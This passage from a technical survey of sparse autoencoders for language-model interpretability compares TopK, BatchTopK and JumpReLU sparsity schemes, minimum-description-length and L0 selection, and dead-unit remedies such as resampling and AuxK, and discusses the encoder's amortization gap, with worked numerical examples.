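L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Always predicting the average activation would give an error of 1. With 131,072 units and k = 32, the formula gives about 0.42. Quadrupling k lowers this to 0.34, and making the dictionary eight times larger instead lowers it to 0.36. The second exponential does not contain n, so it is the error that would remain with an unlimited dictionary, about 0.20 for k = 32. For realistic dictionaries, the predicted error falls steadily as k rises, so no value of k stands out as correct. The fit holds only while k is small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes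 trivial as k approaches that number.

The largest SAE had 16 million units and was trained on 40 billion tokens. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The SAE also scored 98.2 per cent on loss recovered, which uses a baseline where the activations are replaced with zeros. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with compute because zeroing the activations damages a language model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well on loss recovered.

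They did not treat reconstruction as the final goal, and they compared SAEs with k between 32 and 512 on several other measures, which favored different values:

- Simple token patterns explained the units better when k was small.
- Removing a single unit affected fewer of the model's output predictions when k was larger, until the trend reversed at k = 512.
- On 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment, the best single unit for each task became more accurate as k rose and then less accurate.

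These comparisons used GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. At k = 512, many SAE units were active on a large share of inputs, and the units were noticeably harder to interpret. At the other extreme, Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every input perfectly by giving each its own unit, but would reveal nothing about structure.

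The classification tasks are similar to Makhzani and Frey's criterion, since both depend on labels that people supplied. Digit labels cover everything a digit classifier has to do, but the 61 tasks cover only a tiny part of what a language model might represent. Gao and colleagues concede that their measure relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

### One budget for a whole batch

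TopK uses k units for every token, regardless of how much there is to represent. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not the best choice and suggested fixing the average number of active units instead. In GPT-2 small, the two most active units responded to a token's position, one more strongly late in the text and the other early on. They were active on roughly 40 and 35 per cent of tokens, and the cutoff probably kept them inactive on others.

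Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, fix the average by pooling the budget. For a batch of N tokens, their method keeps the N × k largest activations in the whole batch, whichever tokens they belong to. Suppose that a batch has two tokens, the SAE has four units, and k = 2:

| | Activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
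| Token B | 2.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.5, 0.3 | 2.5 |

Both methods keep four activations, but TopK discards a 3 while keeping a 0.3. Suppose the dictionary vectors are perpendicular, have length one, and fit the inputs exactly before any activations are discarded. The squared error is then the sum of the squares of the discarded activations, which is 9.3 for TopK and 0.39 for BatchTopK.

Interpreting a single token requires a code that doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch. So after training, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold, the average, over many batches, of each batch's smallest surviving activation. In the example batch, the smallest surviving activation is 2.5. The result is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all units.

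*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which here act as a penalty for activating a unit. TopK has a different multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. BatchTopK is therefore similar to an L0 penalty, which applies the same λ to every input.

On GPT-2 Small, with k between 16 and 64, BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 2B it again had the lowest reconstruction error, but JumpReLU degraded the language model's predictions less, except at k = 16. With BatchTopK, the number of active units per token ranged from one to more than 80, and many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. BatchTopK avoids the repeated training runs that JumpReLU needs to reach a target L0, but the researcher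 still has to choose the target. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the units.

### Description length

Makhzani and Frey had shown that k changes what a feature is, but they needed labelled images to choose k. *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2010) had already used a criterion for sparse coding that needs no labels. This was minimum description length (MDL), the principle that the best model gives the shortest complete description of the data. Activating another dictionary vector adds bits to record which vector it is and how strong, but saves bits by leaving a smaller error to record. A code should therefore stop growing when the next vector would add more bits than it saves, so nobody has to choose k or λ.

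Ramírez and Sapiro describe their algorithms as "completely parameter free" and test them on image denoising and classification. They returned to the approach in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011). A dictionary can do well at denoising or classification even if its individual vectors are not interpretable, so these tests could not show whether the shortest description is also the most interpretable.

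Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the principle to SAEs. If L0 units out of m are active and each activation takes B bits, a code needs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ m) bits

An open-source SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active units out of 25,000 needs about 1,405 bits per token when B = 7, while the 768 original activations need 5,376. At the other extreme, one could give every possible text of 128 tokens its own unit and activate only that one. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this would take 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still needs the fewest bits of the three, but by a much smaller margin. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the SAE, because it explains only 93 per cent of the variance while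 the other two codes are exact.

Their experiment on MNIST is better evidence. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 values and compared those with the same reconstruction error. SAEs with small dictionaries and many active units learned fragments of digits, and SAEs with large dictionaries and few active units learned nearly whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description length fell between these extremes and learned strokes that several digits could share. Makhzani and Frey had seen the same progression with a fixed dictionary of 1,000 units. They used classification error to find the useful part of it, which requires labels, while description length does not.

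Minimising description length can also prevent an SAE from adding features just to make its code sparser. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10 per cent of inputs. An SAE can give each its own unit, or use three units that are never active together, for A alone, B alone, and both. The three-unit version always has the lower L0, because an input with both features activates one unit rather than two. If A and B are independent, L0 falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but recording which units are active takes slightly more information, 0.95 bits per input rather than 0.94. If both are present on 8 per cent of inputs, the three-unit version needs only 0.69 bits. By this criterion, a combination should get its own unit only when it is common enough.

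The criterion has been less useful on language models. Bricken and colleagues had already tried total information and found that it sometimes favored codes with hundreds of active units. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) raise the more basic objection that description lengths are comparable only between SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error. For a dictionary of a given size, changing L0 also changes the error, so the method can't choose L0 on its own.

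### When L0 is too low

Conjecture's toy experiments suggested that a rough choice of λ might be good enough, since the SAEs recovered the planted features over a roughly tenfold range. Larger dictionaries seemed to need a larger λ, probably at least in part because the researchers had divided the L1 term by the number of units. Doubling the dictionary therefore halved the penalty on each activation. Sharkey later listed this division among his regrets about the work.

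Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 itself and found much less room for error. Their smallest example has five perpendicular features, each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so two are present on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active units learned all five features exactly. They then started a second SAE from this solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active units. Training moved it away from the solution, and the units for the other four features each took on a component of the first. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those units took on a negative component of it.

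If the budget allows too few active units, a unit can reduce the error by also reconstructing part of a feature whose own unit is left out. Suppose that features A and B both have strength 1, and that A is present on 80 per cent of the inputs that contain B and is rare elsewhere. If only one unit may be active and it represents B correctly, the squared error is 1 whenever A is also present, which averages 0.8 over inputs with B. A unit that reconstructs B plus 0.8 of A has an error of 0.04 when both are present and 0.64 when B is alone, which averages 0.16. The second unit therefore reconstructs these inputs better, even though it represents neither feature correctly.

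The same happened with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent will move away from it. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also produced mixed features, but many units were still correct, whereas none were at an L0 of 5.

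This result weakens evidence that SAE researchers routinely use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues, compare designs partly by their reconstruction error at a given L0. Below the true L0, a perfect SAE would have a higher error than one with mixed features. A lower error at a small L0 therefore can't establish that an SAE's units are more accurate, though this does not show that Gated, JumpReLU or TopK SAEs are worse than they seemed.

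JumpReLU SAEs may explain why Conjecture's results seemed less sensitive to the sparsity setting. In the 50-feature setting, their L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ. At least on clean toy data, training with a penalty can bring L0 close to the correct value without the researcher knowing it, whereas TopK and BatchTopK use the number the researcher sets. The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. SAEs recovered the features when L0 fell from 20 to 11, but kept many wrong ones when it rose from 2 to 11. Makhzani and Frey had also lowered k during training, to avoid dead units.

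Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign. If units mix in components of the same features, their dictionary vectors become more alike. The proposed measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of dictionary vectors:

c_dec = (2 / (m(m − 1))) Σ_{i<j} |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

On the toy data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 units on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, classifiers limited to a few SAE units also did best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

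The measure needs no labels, but the evidence that it works on language models comes from labelled tasks. On one layer of Gemma it was almost flat over a long range of L0, so its inventors recommend using it to rule out values that are much too low, not to find an exact optimum. An exact optimum may not exist, because at an L0 of 750 some units seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that this L0 was too high for some units and too low for others.

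### Rare features near the cutoff

Raising k has a drawback that neither reconstruction error nor c_dec measures directly. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity, which they define as the probability that a unit active on a sentence is also active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, and separately examined rare units, which were active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs.

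| k | Average sensitivity of rare units |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 |
| 64 | 0.591 |
| 128 | 0.497 |

Dictionary size made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as k rose. In the largest dictionary, the error fell from 1.35 at k = 32 to 0.89 at k = 128.

Huang and colleagues trace the losses to the cutoff between the units ranked k and k + 1. At k = 128, the scores of these two units differed by less than 0.01 on 54 per cent of inputs, compared with 10 per cent at k = 32, so a slight change in wording could reverse their order. In one case, a rare unit ranked 128th on the original sentence fell to 155th and dropped out when the sentence was reworded without changing its meaning. An extra training term that keeps such units ranked above their closest competing units raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 on sentences not used to design it. It gave a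 smaller gain on a Qwen model and none on Gemma.

The comparison across k used only 148 sentence pairs. It averaged activations over all the tokens in each sentence, although the SAEs had been trained mainly on single tokens. A larger k also changes which units count as rare, so the three averages cover different sets of features.

Even so, the result complicates the advice to raise L0 to around 200. Someone who uses a rare unit to flag a topic needs it to respond however the text is phrased, and a larger k in a TopK SAE can make that less likely. But a unit that still responds when the text is reworded does not necessarily represent only one feature. A unit that mixes several related features might respond more consistently, because any of them can help activate it. The higher sensitivity at k = 32 is therefore compatible with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim that such SAEs are too sparse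 to learn the right features.

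## Units that never activate

Some units in a trained SAE respond to no input, and researchers call them dead units. They waste computation and leave fewer dictionary vectors for reconstructing the data. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE from 2024 that had 34 million units, of which only 12 million were alive.

### How a unit dies

A unit's activation is f = ReLU(z), with z = w·(x − b_d) + b, where w is the unit's row of encoder weights and b is its bias. Let d be its dictionary vector and r = x − x̂ the reconstruction error. On an input with z > 0, the gradients of the loss are

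∂L/∂b = λ − 2d·r

∂L/∂w = (λ − 2d·r)(x − b_d)

∂L/∂d = −2f r

On an input with z < 0, the gradients for the unit's weights, bias and dictionary vector are all zero. If z is negative on every input, training no longer changes them. The unit can then recover only by accident, for instance if a change in the shared offset b_d raises z above zero. Conjecture's researchers describe this as a classic problem with ReLU networks.

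The first gradient also shows how units stop activating. Gradient descent lowers an active unit's bias whenever d·r is less than λ/2, meaning the unit removes too little error to offset its penalty. If a unit's vector matches nothing in the data, its bias will therefore fall until the unit stops activating. One bad step can also deactivate a useful unit. If the unit's highest z on any input is 0.3, lowering its bias by 0.1 leaves it active on some inputs, so later steps can undo the mistake, but lowering the bias by 0.4 deactivates the unit permanently.

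This may be why Bricken and colleagues found more dead units when the learning rate was too high or the batches too small, since large or noisy steps overshoot more often. Other factors they list are redundant data (too many tokens from one passage, or repeated passes over the same data), too many training steps, and the choice of optimizer.

TopK SAEs have no penalty that pushes activations down, but only the k units with the highest pre-activations receive a gradient on each input. A unit can have a high pre-activation on every input and still be dead if k others are always higher. Training also improves the selected units on the inputs where they are selected, which makes it harder for the others to enter the top k.

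Researchers count a unit as dead if it stays inactive for a set period, but they use different periods. Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million activation vectors, while Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens. A unit active on one token in ten million has a 37 per cent chance of being counted as dead over Gao's period and almost no chance over Bricken's, so the rates of dead units that different teams report are not directly comparable.

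### Helping the losers

The TopK version of the problem is much older than SAEs. In competitive learning, the unit whose weight vector lies closest to the input wins, and only the winner moves toward that input. A unit that starts far from all the data never wins, so it never moves. David Rumelhart and David Zipser described two solutions in 1985. One was "leaky learning", in which the losers also move toward each input but much more slowly, so that even a unit that never wins eventually reaches the data. The other was to make a unit more sensitive the longer it goes without winning.

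DeSieno's *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (1988) gives rarely winning units an explicit advantage. The network keeps a running average pᵢ of how often each of its m units wins, and the winner is the unit with the smallest value of

‖x − wᵢ‖² − C(1/m − pᵢ)

where C sets the strength of the correction. Take two units, with C = 1. One has a squared distance of 1 from the input and has won 90 per cent of the time, and the other has a squared distance of 1.5 and has won 10 per cent of the time. Their adjusted scores are 1.4 and 1.1, so the second unit wins and gets to learn.

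The idea became a standard tool. The Neural Network Toolbox's *Bias Learning Rule (learncon)* (2005), a MATLAB manual page, explains dead neurons and describes a rule that applies the same kind of bias. Dlugosz, Talaska and Pedrycz (2010), in *Realization of the Conscience Mechanism in CMOS Implementation*, built the mechanism out of transistors.

### Fixing how often a unit is active

Autoencoder researchers had another way to keep units in use. The penalty on average activity that the groups around Lee and Hinton used has the form

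ρ ln(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

where ρ is the target and ρ̂ is the unit's average activation. This is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when ρ̂ equals ρ and grows without limit as ρ̂ approaches zero.

The penalty works well with sigmoid units, whose activations are always above zero. If such a unit has activation s on every input, the penalty's gradient with respect to the unit's bias is s − ρ, so a nearly silent unit gets a steady upward push of about ρ. A dead ReLU unit gets no push, because a small change in its bias leaves its average activation at exactly zero. Adding this penalty to a modern SAE could therefore help keep units alive but could not revive dead ones.

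Makhzani and Frey used a stricter rule, which they called lifetime sparsity, in their winner-take-all autoencoders, first posted in 2014. The rule keeps each unit's largest activations across a batch and sets the rest to zero. In the two-token batch from the comparison of TopK and BatchTopK, the activations are (5, 4, 3, 0.5) for token A and (2.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for token B. TopK with k = 2 keeps only the first two units on both tokens, so the other two get no gradient. Keeping the largest activation of each unit gives all four a gradient, but all four activations come from token A, which leaves token B with an empty code.

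The conscience rule, the KL penalty and lifetime sparsity all push units toward the same frequency of use. This suits language poorly. Bricken and colleagues report that their units are typically active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens. Their batches contained 8,192 activation vectors, so even one guaranteed activation per batch would make the rarest units active over 100 times too often. Most of those activations would be unrelated to the unit's feature.

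### Starting with a larger k

In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey dealt with dead units without assuming that units activate equally often. They noticed that with a small k, such as 15 on MNIST, the first few epochs of training assign individual units to groups of images, much as k-means clustering does. Those units stay among the k most active and keep improving, while the others never change. Makhzani and Frey therefore started with k = 100, lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training, and kept it there. By the time k was small, every unit had learned something and had a reasonable chance of being among the k most active.

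Gao and colleagues relied on other methods to prevent dead units, but their comparison SAEs for GPT-4 use a similar schedule, in which the L1 penalty rises to full strength over the first 5 per cent of training. Both schedules let units learn before sparsity becomes strict.

### Replacing dead units

Clustering programs often move an empty cluster's center to a data point far from every other center. K-SVD, a 2006 dictionary-learning algorithm that generalizes k-means, alternates between finding a sparse code for every input and updating the dictionary one vector at a time. If too few inputs use a vector, K-SVD can similarly replace it with the input that the rest of the dictionary reconstructs worst.

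Bricken and colleagues call their own procedure resampling. It has six steps, most of which have a counterpart in K-SVD:

| Step | Resampling (2023) | K-SVD (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find unused units | At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, list the units that were inactive for the last 12,500 steps | Find vectors that too few inputs use |
| 2. Measure errors | Compute the loss on 819,200 random inputs | Measure how well the other vectors represent each input |
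| 3. Choose a replacement | Give each input a probability proportional to its squared loss, and draw one per dead unit | Take the worst-represented input |
| 4. Change the dictionary | Scale the input to length one and use it as the dictionary vector | Same |
| 5. Change the encoder | Use the same direction, at 0.2 times the average length of live units' encoder weights, with zero bias | No encoder |
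| 6. Reset the optimizer | Clear the stored values that the Adam optimizer keeps for the changed weights | No such optimizer |

The first four steps are nearly the same in both procedures. The main difference is that resampling chooses inputs at random, with probability proportional to the square of their loss. If three inputs have losses of 1, 2 and 3, it picks them with probabilities of 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. Random selection is useful when thousands of units need replacing at once, because always taking the worst input would give them all the same vector.

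Steps 5 and 6 are new because an SAE has to learn its encoder, whereas K-SVD computes fresh codes in every round. A revived unit with full-sized encoder weights could suddenly interfere with units that already work, so the factor of 0.2 makes it respond only weakly at first. Resampling still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge. But it worked better than no resampling or giving dead units new random weights, which is also a known alternative in dictionary learning.

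When two dictionary vectors become nearly identical, K-SVD also replaces one of them in the same way. Resampling replaces only inactive SAE units, so it leaves duplicates in place because they are still active.

### Training dead units on the remaining error

Replacement interrupts training, so researchers looked for a way to give dead units a continuous signal. In early 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton at Anthropic proposed ghost gradients. Their method runs the dead units a second time with an exponential function in place of the ReLU, which guarantees a nonzero gradient. It scales the dead units' combined output to half the length of the reconstruction error and trains them to match that error. It also rescales this extra loss term to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss.

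Gao and colleagues use a simpler version, which they call AuxK. For each input it takes the error e = x − x̂ that the live units leave. It then selects the dead units with the highest z, typically 512 of them, and uses them to form a reconstruction ê of that error. The total loss is

L + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. Dead units compete only with one another for these places, so they can learn even if they would lose to every live unit. The term adds about 10 per cent to the cost of training.

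AuxK resembles leaky learning in that losing units get a weaker version of the training signal. But Rumelhart and Zipser's losing units move toward the whole input, including the parts that other units already represent well, while AuxK directs dead units toward the part of the input that the reconstruction misses. Resampling is also less precise than AuxK, because it picks badly reconstructed inputs but copies the whole input into the dictionary.

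As the other part of the remedy, Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each unit initially detects the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Two independent random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value. A unit that starts with unrelated encoder and decoder vectors will increase the error on about half the inputs that activate it, so training will tend to silence it. Makhzani and Frey's autoencoder avoided this mismatch because its encoder and decoder shared a matrix throughout training. Gao and colleagues match the two only at the start, which leaves the encoder free to change later.

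Without AuxK or the matched initialization, up to 90 per cent of the units died in a 2-million-unit SAE on GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the combination of the two remedies, and report that only 7 per cent of the units were dead in their 16-million-unit SAE for GPT-4. These figures come from different language models and dictionary sizes, so they are not a controlled comparison. With either remedy, the number of dead units generally rose early in training and then fell. Bricken and colleagues had instead found that longer training produced more dead units.

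The older remedies may still have been adequate. In the same paper, the ReLU and Gated SAEs on GPT-2 small, which had four rounds of resampling, ended up with no more dead units than the TopK SAEs. So did the GPT-4 versions with the gradually rising L1 penalty.

### The geometry of the L1 objective

All of these methods revive or protect units without changing the objective that kills them. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, preprint, May 2026) argues that the objective is the problem, because combining an L1 penalty with heavily overlapping dictionary vectors causes both dead units and shrinkage. The best code can then change abruptly when the input changes slightly, and an encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU can't reproduce those changes.

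Two overlapping vectors show the instability. Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.99 and c, the penalty from the one-unit example of shrinkage, is 0.2. An input of length 1 exactly halfway between them has the best code (0.45, 0.45). If the input moves by 0.07 toward the first vector and away from the second, the best code becomes (0.91, 0). An encoder that cannot reproduce such switches may learn to use only one of the two units. Once the other unit's z is negative on every input, that unit gets no gradient and stays dead.

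The proposed remedy, the adaptive elastic net, combines two methods from regression. The elastic net adds a penalty on the squared activations, which makes it cheaper to share activity between similar vectors. In the example, adding 0.1 times the sum of squares gives codes of (0.43, 0.43) and (0.48, 0.39), so the switch disappears. The other part is an adaptive L1 penalty like Zou's. Chaudhry and colleagues multiply each unit's penalty by

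wᵢ = √(h_ref / h̄ᵢ)

where h̄ᵢ is a running average of the unit's activation and h_ref is the mean of those averages over the most active 5 per cent of units. They keep the weight between 0.01 and 10. A unit four times as active as the reference gets half the usual penalty, which reduces its shrinkage, while a unit with a hundredth of the reference activity gets ten times the penalty. This is the reverse of DeSieno's rule. It could easily kill units that are slow to learn, so Chaudhry and colleagues phase the weights in only after a warm-up period.

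They compared the method with TopK on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, using 131,072 units:

| Approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, adaptive elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

The adaptive elastic net kept more units alive but reconstructed the activations much less well. The TopK dictionaries also contained at least one pair of vectors with a cosine similarity that rounds to 1, the kind of duplicate that K-SVD's companion rule would have removed. On the smaller Pythia-70m, which method had fewer dead units depended on L0. At an L0 near 32, TopK had 13.9 per cent dead units and the adaptive elastic net 1.3 per cent, but at an L0 near 16, TopK had 2.3 per cent and the adaptive elastic net 6.6 per cent.

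TopK had no auxiliary loss or resampling in these comparisons, so they do not show whether the new method does better than a normally trained TopK SAE. They are also weak evidence about L1 geometry, because TopK has no L1 penalty. A synthetic experiment does support the broader claim that overlap between vectors causes dead units. All methods worked reasonably well when the planted vectors were independent, but when the vectors shared a strong common component, TopK lost over 95 per cent of its units and the adaptive elastic net lost about 41 per cent.

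The reason the new method helps is less clear. Chaudhry and colleagues say it uses units more evenly on Pythia because it penalizes highly active ones more heavily, yet their formula gives those units smaller weights. Some shrinkage also remained. At an L0 near 128, the method scored 0.876 on their shrinkage measure, where higher is better, compared with 0.954 for TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that some of the dead units on Llama result from too little training data. The SAEs there were trained on about 400 million tokens, a hundredth of what Gao and colleagues used for their largest SAE.

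### Whether dead units are a fault

Conjecture's researchers treated dead units as a sign that a dictionary had more units than the data had features, since the extra units should go unused. On their synthetic data, too strong an L1 penalty also produced dead units. Among the settings without dead units, the one with the largest dictionary and strongest penalty fell within the range where the SAE recovered the planted features best.

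On the small language model, even the largest dictionaries had no dead units. Conjecture's researchers took this as very weak evidence that the model's 256-dimensional activations held over 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving a number, because many readers took it too seriously. If he was right that the SAEs were trained too briefly, surplus units may not have had time to stop activating.

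Later results make dead units an even less reliable guide to dictionary size. In the SAE where up to 90 per cent of units died, a different initialization and an auxiliary loss kept most of them alive and improved the reconstruction, so the data still had structure for those units to represent. The number of dead units can show that a dictionary is too large only if training reliably finds a use for every unit that could have one.

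A live unit is not necessarily useful. Bricken and colleagues wanted every unit to be either meaningful or dead, but many were neither. When they plotted how often units were active, they often found two groups. In one dictionary, units in the first group were active on about one token in 100,000, and units in the second on about one in 10 million. They called the second group the ultralow density cluster. Almost all the units in the first group were interpretable, and almost none in the second were. Longer training killed more of the second group, so Bricken and colleagues judged their SAEs by the number of units in the first group rather than by the number of dead units alone.

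*Towards Monosemanticity* suggests that the ultralow density cluster may be an artifact of SAE training. Neel Nanda's replication, published as a comment on the paper, found mixed evidence. His SAE had no dead units, but more than half of its units were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction, so they detected roughly the same thing, though their dictionary vectors differed. On one input, 95 per cent of them were active together. Counting dead units would not reveal this redundancy. The same direction appeared in SAEs with different random starting points, which suggests that it reflects something in the language model. But when Nanda trained an SAE that could not use that direction, another cluster formed around a new one.

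## What a single-pass encoder misses

An SAE can have no dead units and a perfect dictionary and still give the wrong code for an input. Its encoder gets a single pass, while sparse coding searches for each code separately. The resulting loss in code quality is the amortization gap. If L(x, f) is the loss when code f represents input x, and the dictionary stays fixed, the gap is the average over inputs of

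L(x, encoder(x)) − min over f of L(x, f)

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) took the term "amortisation gap" from statistical inference and proved that an ordinary SAE encoder can't close the gap completely. Other SAE researchers have adopted the term, including Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues in their work on image models, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026).

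### Three overlapping vectors

Take a dictionary with three vectors in two dimensions:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), d₃ = (0, 1)

Suppose only one feature is active at a time, at any positive strength s. Unit 2 should output s when the input is s·d₂, and zero when the input is s·d₁ or s·d₃. No ReLU unit can do this. If its weights are w and its bias is b, outputting s at every strength requires w·d₂ = 1 and b = 0. Outputting zero for the other two features then requires w·d₁ and w·d₃ to be zero or negative. But d₂ = 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₃, so w·d₂ would also be zero or negative and could not equal 1.

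A negative bias solves the problem at only one strength. With w = 5d₂ and b = −4, the unit's activation is 1 on d₂ and 0 on the other vectors. When the strength doubles, its activation is 6 on 2d₂ instead of 2, and 4 on 2d₁ instead of 0. A JumpReLU unit is more flexible, but in this example it can be exact only if the strongest activation is less than 1.4 times the weakest.

TopK with k = 1 gets every case right if the encoder weights equal the dictionary vectors. The input s·d₁ gives inner products of s, 0.8s and 0, the input s·d₂ gives 0.8s, s and 0.6s, and the input s·d₃ gives 0, 0.6s and s. The largest always belongs to the correct unit and equals the feature's strength. TopK succeeds because it compares the units with one another, whereas a ReLU unit's output depends only on its own weighted sum.

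### Two active features

TopK loses this advantage when two or more features can be active together. Let M = W_e W_d, so that the entry M_ij is the amount that feature j, at strength 1, adds to the pre-activation of unit i. If features i and j are active at strengths s_i and s_j, the pre-activation of unit i is

M_ii s_i + M_ij s_j + b_i

where b_i collects all the constant terms. TopK passes this number on unchanged, so it has to equal s_i whatever the two strengths are. That is possible only if M_ii = 1, M_ij = 0 and b_i = 0. If every pair of features can occur together, M must be the identity matrix, whose rank is m, the number of units. But M is the product of a matrix that compresses codes into n dimensions and a matrix that expands them again, so its rank is at most n. For 4,096 units and 512 dimensions, M would need rank 4,096 and can have at most 512.

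O'Neill and colleagues reach the same contradiction for ReLU encoders in their published proof. They assume that at least two features can be active at once and that the dictionary allows exact recovery in principle. When feature j is active alone, unit i must output zero, so M_ij can't be positive. When i and j are both active, unit i must still have exactly the activation s_i, so M_ij can't be negative either. All the off-diagonal entries must therefore be zero, which is impossible given the rank of M. The first step doesn't apply to TopK, because an unselected TopK unit may have a positive pre-activation, but the requirement on active pairs is enough by itself. O'Neill and colleagues leave TopK and JumpReLU SAEs to future work.

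The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that a one-pass encoder must get at least one code wrong, but not how many or by how much. Earlier proofs, which O'Neill and colleagues discuss in an appendix, had shown that a ReLU autoencoder can find the right active units with high probability if its weights start near the true dictionary and the codes are random. These results are compatible with the theorem because they allow for occasional failures and approximate answers. The size of the gap on a language model is therefore an empirical question.

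### When one pass finds the right units

Choosing the right units is easier than getting their strengths right, and Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which one pass is enough. Let μ be the largest absolute inner product between any two dictionary vectors of length one, and let z₁ and z_k be the largest and smallest of the k true strengths. The k largest inner products identify the right units if

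kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

The proof compares the worst cases. Interference from the other active features can lower a correct unit's inner product to about z_k − kμz₁, and can raise an incorrect unit's to at most kμz₁. The condition keeps the first number above the second.

Language-model dictionaries contain too many vectors to meet this condition except at very low k. The Welch bound implies that any 16,896 vectors in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.035. Even if the vectors were arranged as well as possible, the condition would hold only up to k = 14 if all the active features were equally strong, and only up to k = 3 if the strongest were four times as strong as the weakest. One pass can still succeed when the condition fails, as it does in the three-vector example, where μ is 0.8. In practice, interference from many features also partly cancels out,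 while the proof assumes the worst case, in which it all adds up.

Makhzani and Frey derived their k-sparse autoencoder from an iterative method that picks the units with the k largest inner products, solves for the strengths that best reconstruct the input, uses the remaining error to revise the selection, and repeats. The autoencoder performs only the first selection. They argued that the vectors in a trained dictionary must overlap little enough for this to work, because the reconstruction error becomes small. This doesn't follow from their theorem, which gives a condition that is sufficient but not necessary. Toy experiments by Conjecture and by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also produced accurate reconstructions from the wrong vectors.

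### Encoders that learn from a search

Machine-learning researchers had faced this trade-off between speed and accuracy before 2010. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, trained an encoder alongside a search. They called the method predictive sparse decomposition. In the notation used for SAEs, its loss is

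‖x − W_d f‖² + λ‖f‖₁ + α‖f − F(x)‖²

where F(x) = G tanh(Wx + b) is the encoder's prediction and G scales each unit's output. For each image patch, gradient descent starts from the prediction and searches for the code f that minimizes the loss. The algorithm then adjusts the dictionary and the encoder slightly and moves on to the next patch. Because of the third term, the search prefers codes that the encoder can predict, and the dictionary adapts to those codes.

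The constant α connects sparse coding to SAEs. At α = 0, the encoder does not affect the codes, and the method is ordinary sparse coding with an encoder trained on the side. As α approaches infinity, the code must equal the encoder's prediction, and the method becomes an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tried this limit and reported, without giving figures, that it worked well when there were about as many units as input dimensions. They got better features with a finite α when the dictionary was highly overcomplete. Interpretability researchers later used the autoencoder version with such dictionaries. The 2008 finding may not carry over to language models, but it was a reason to expect problems.

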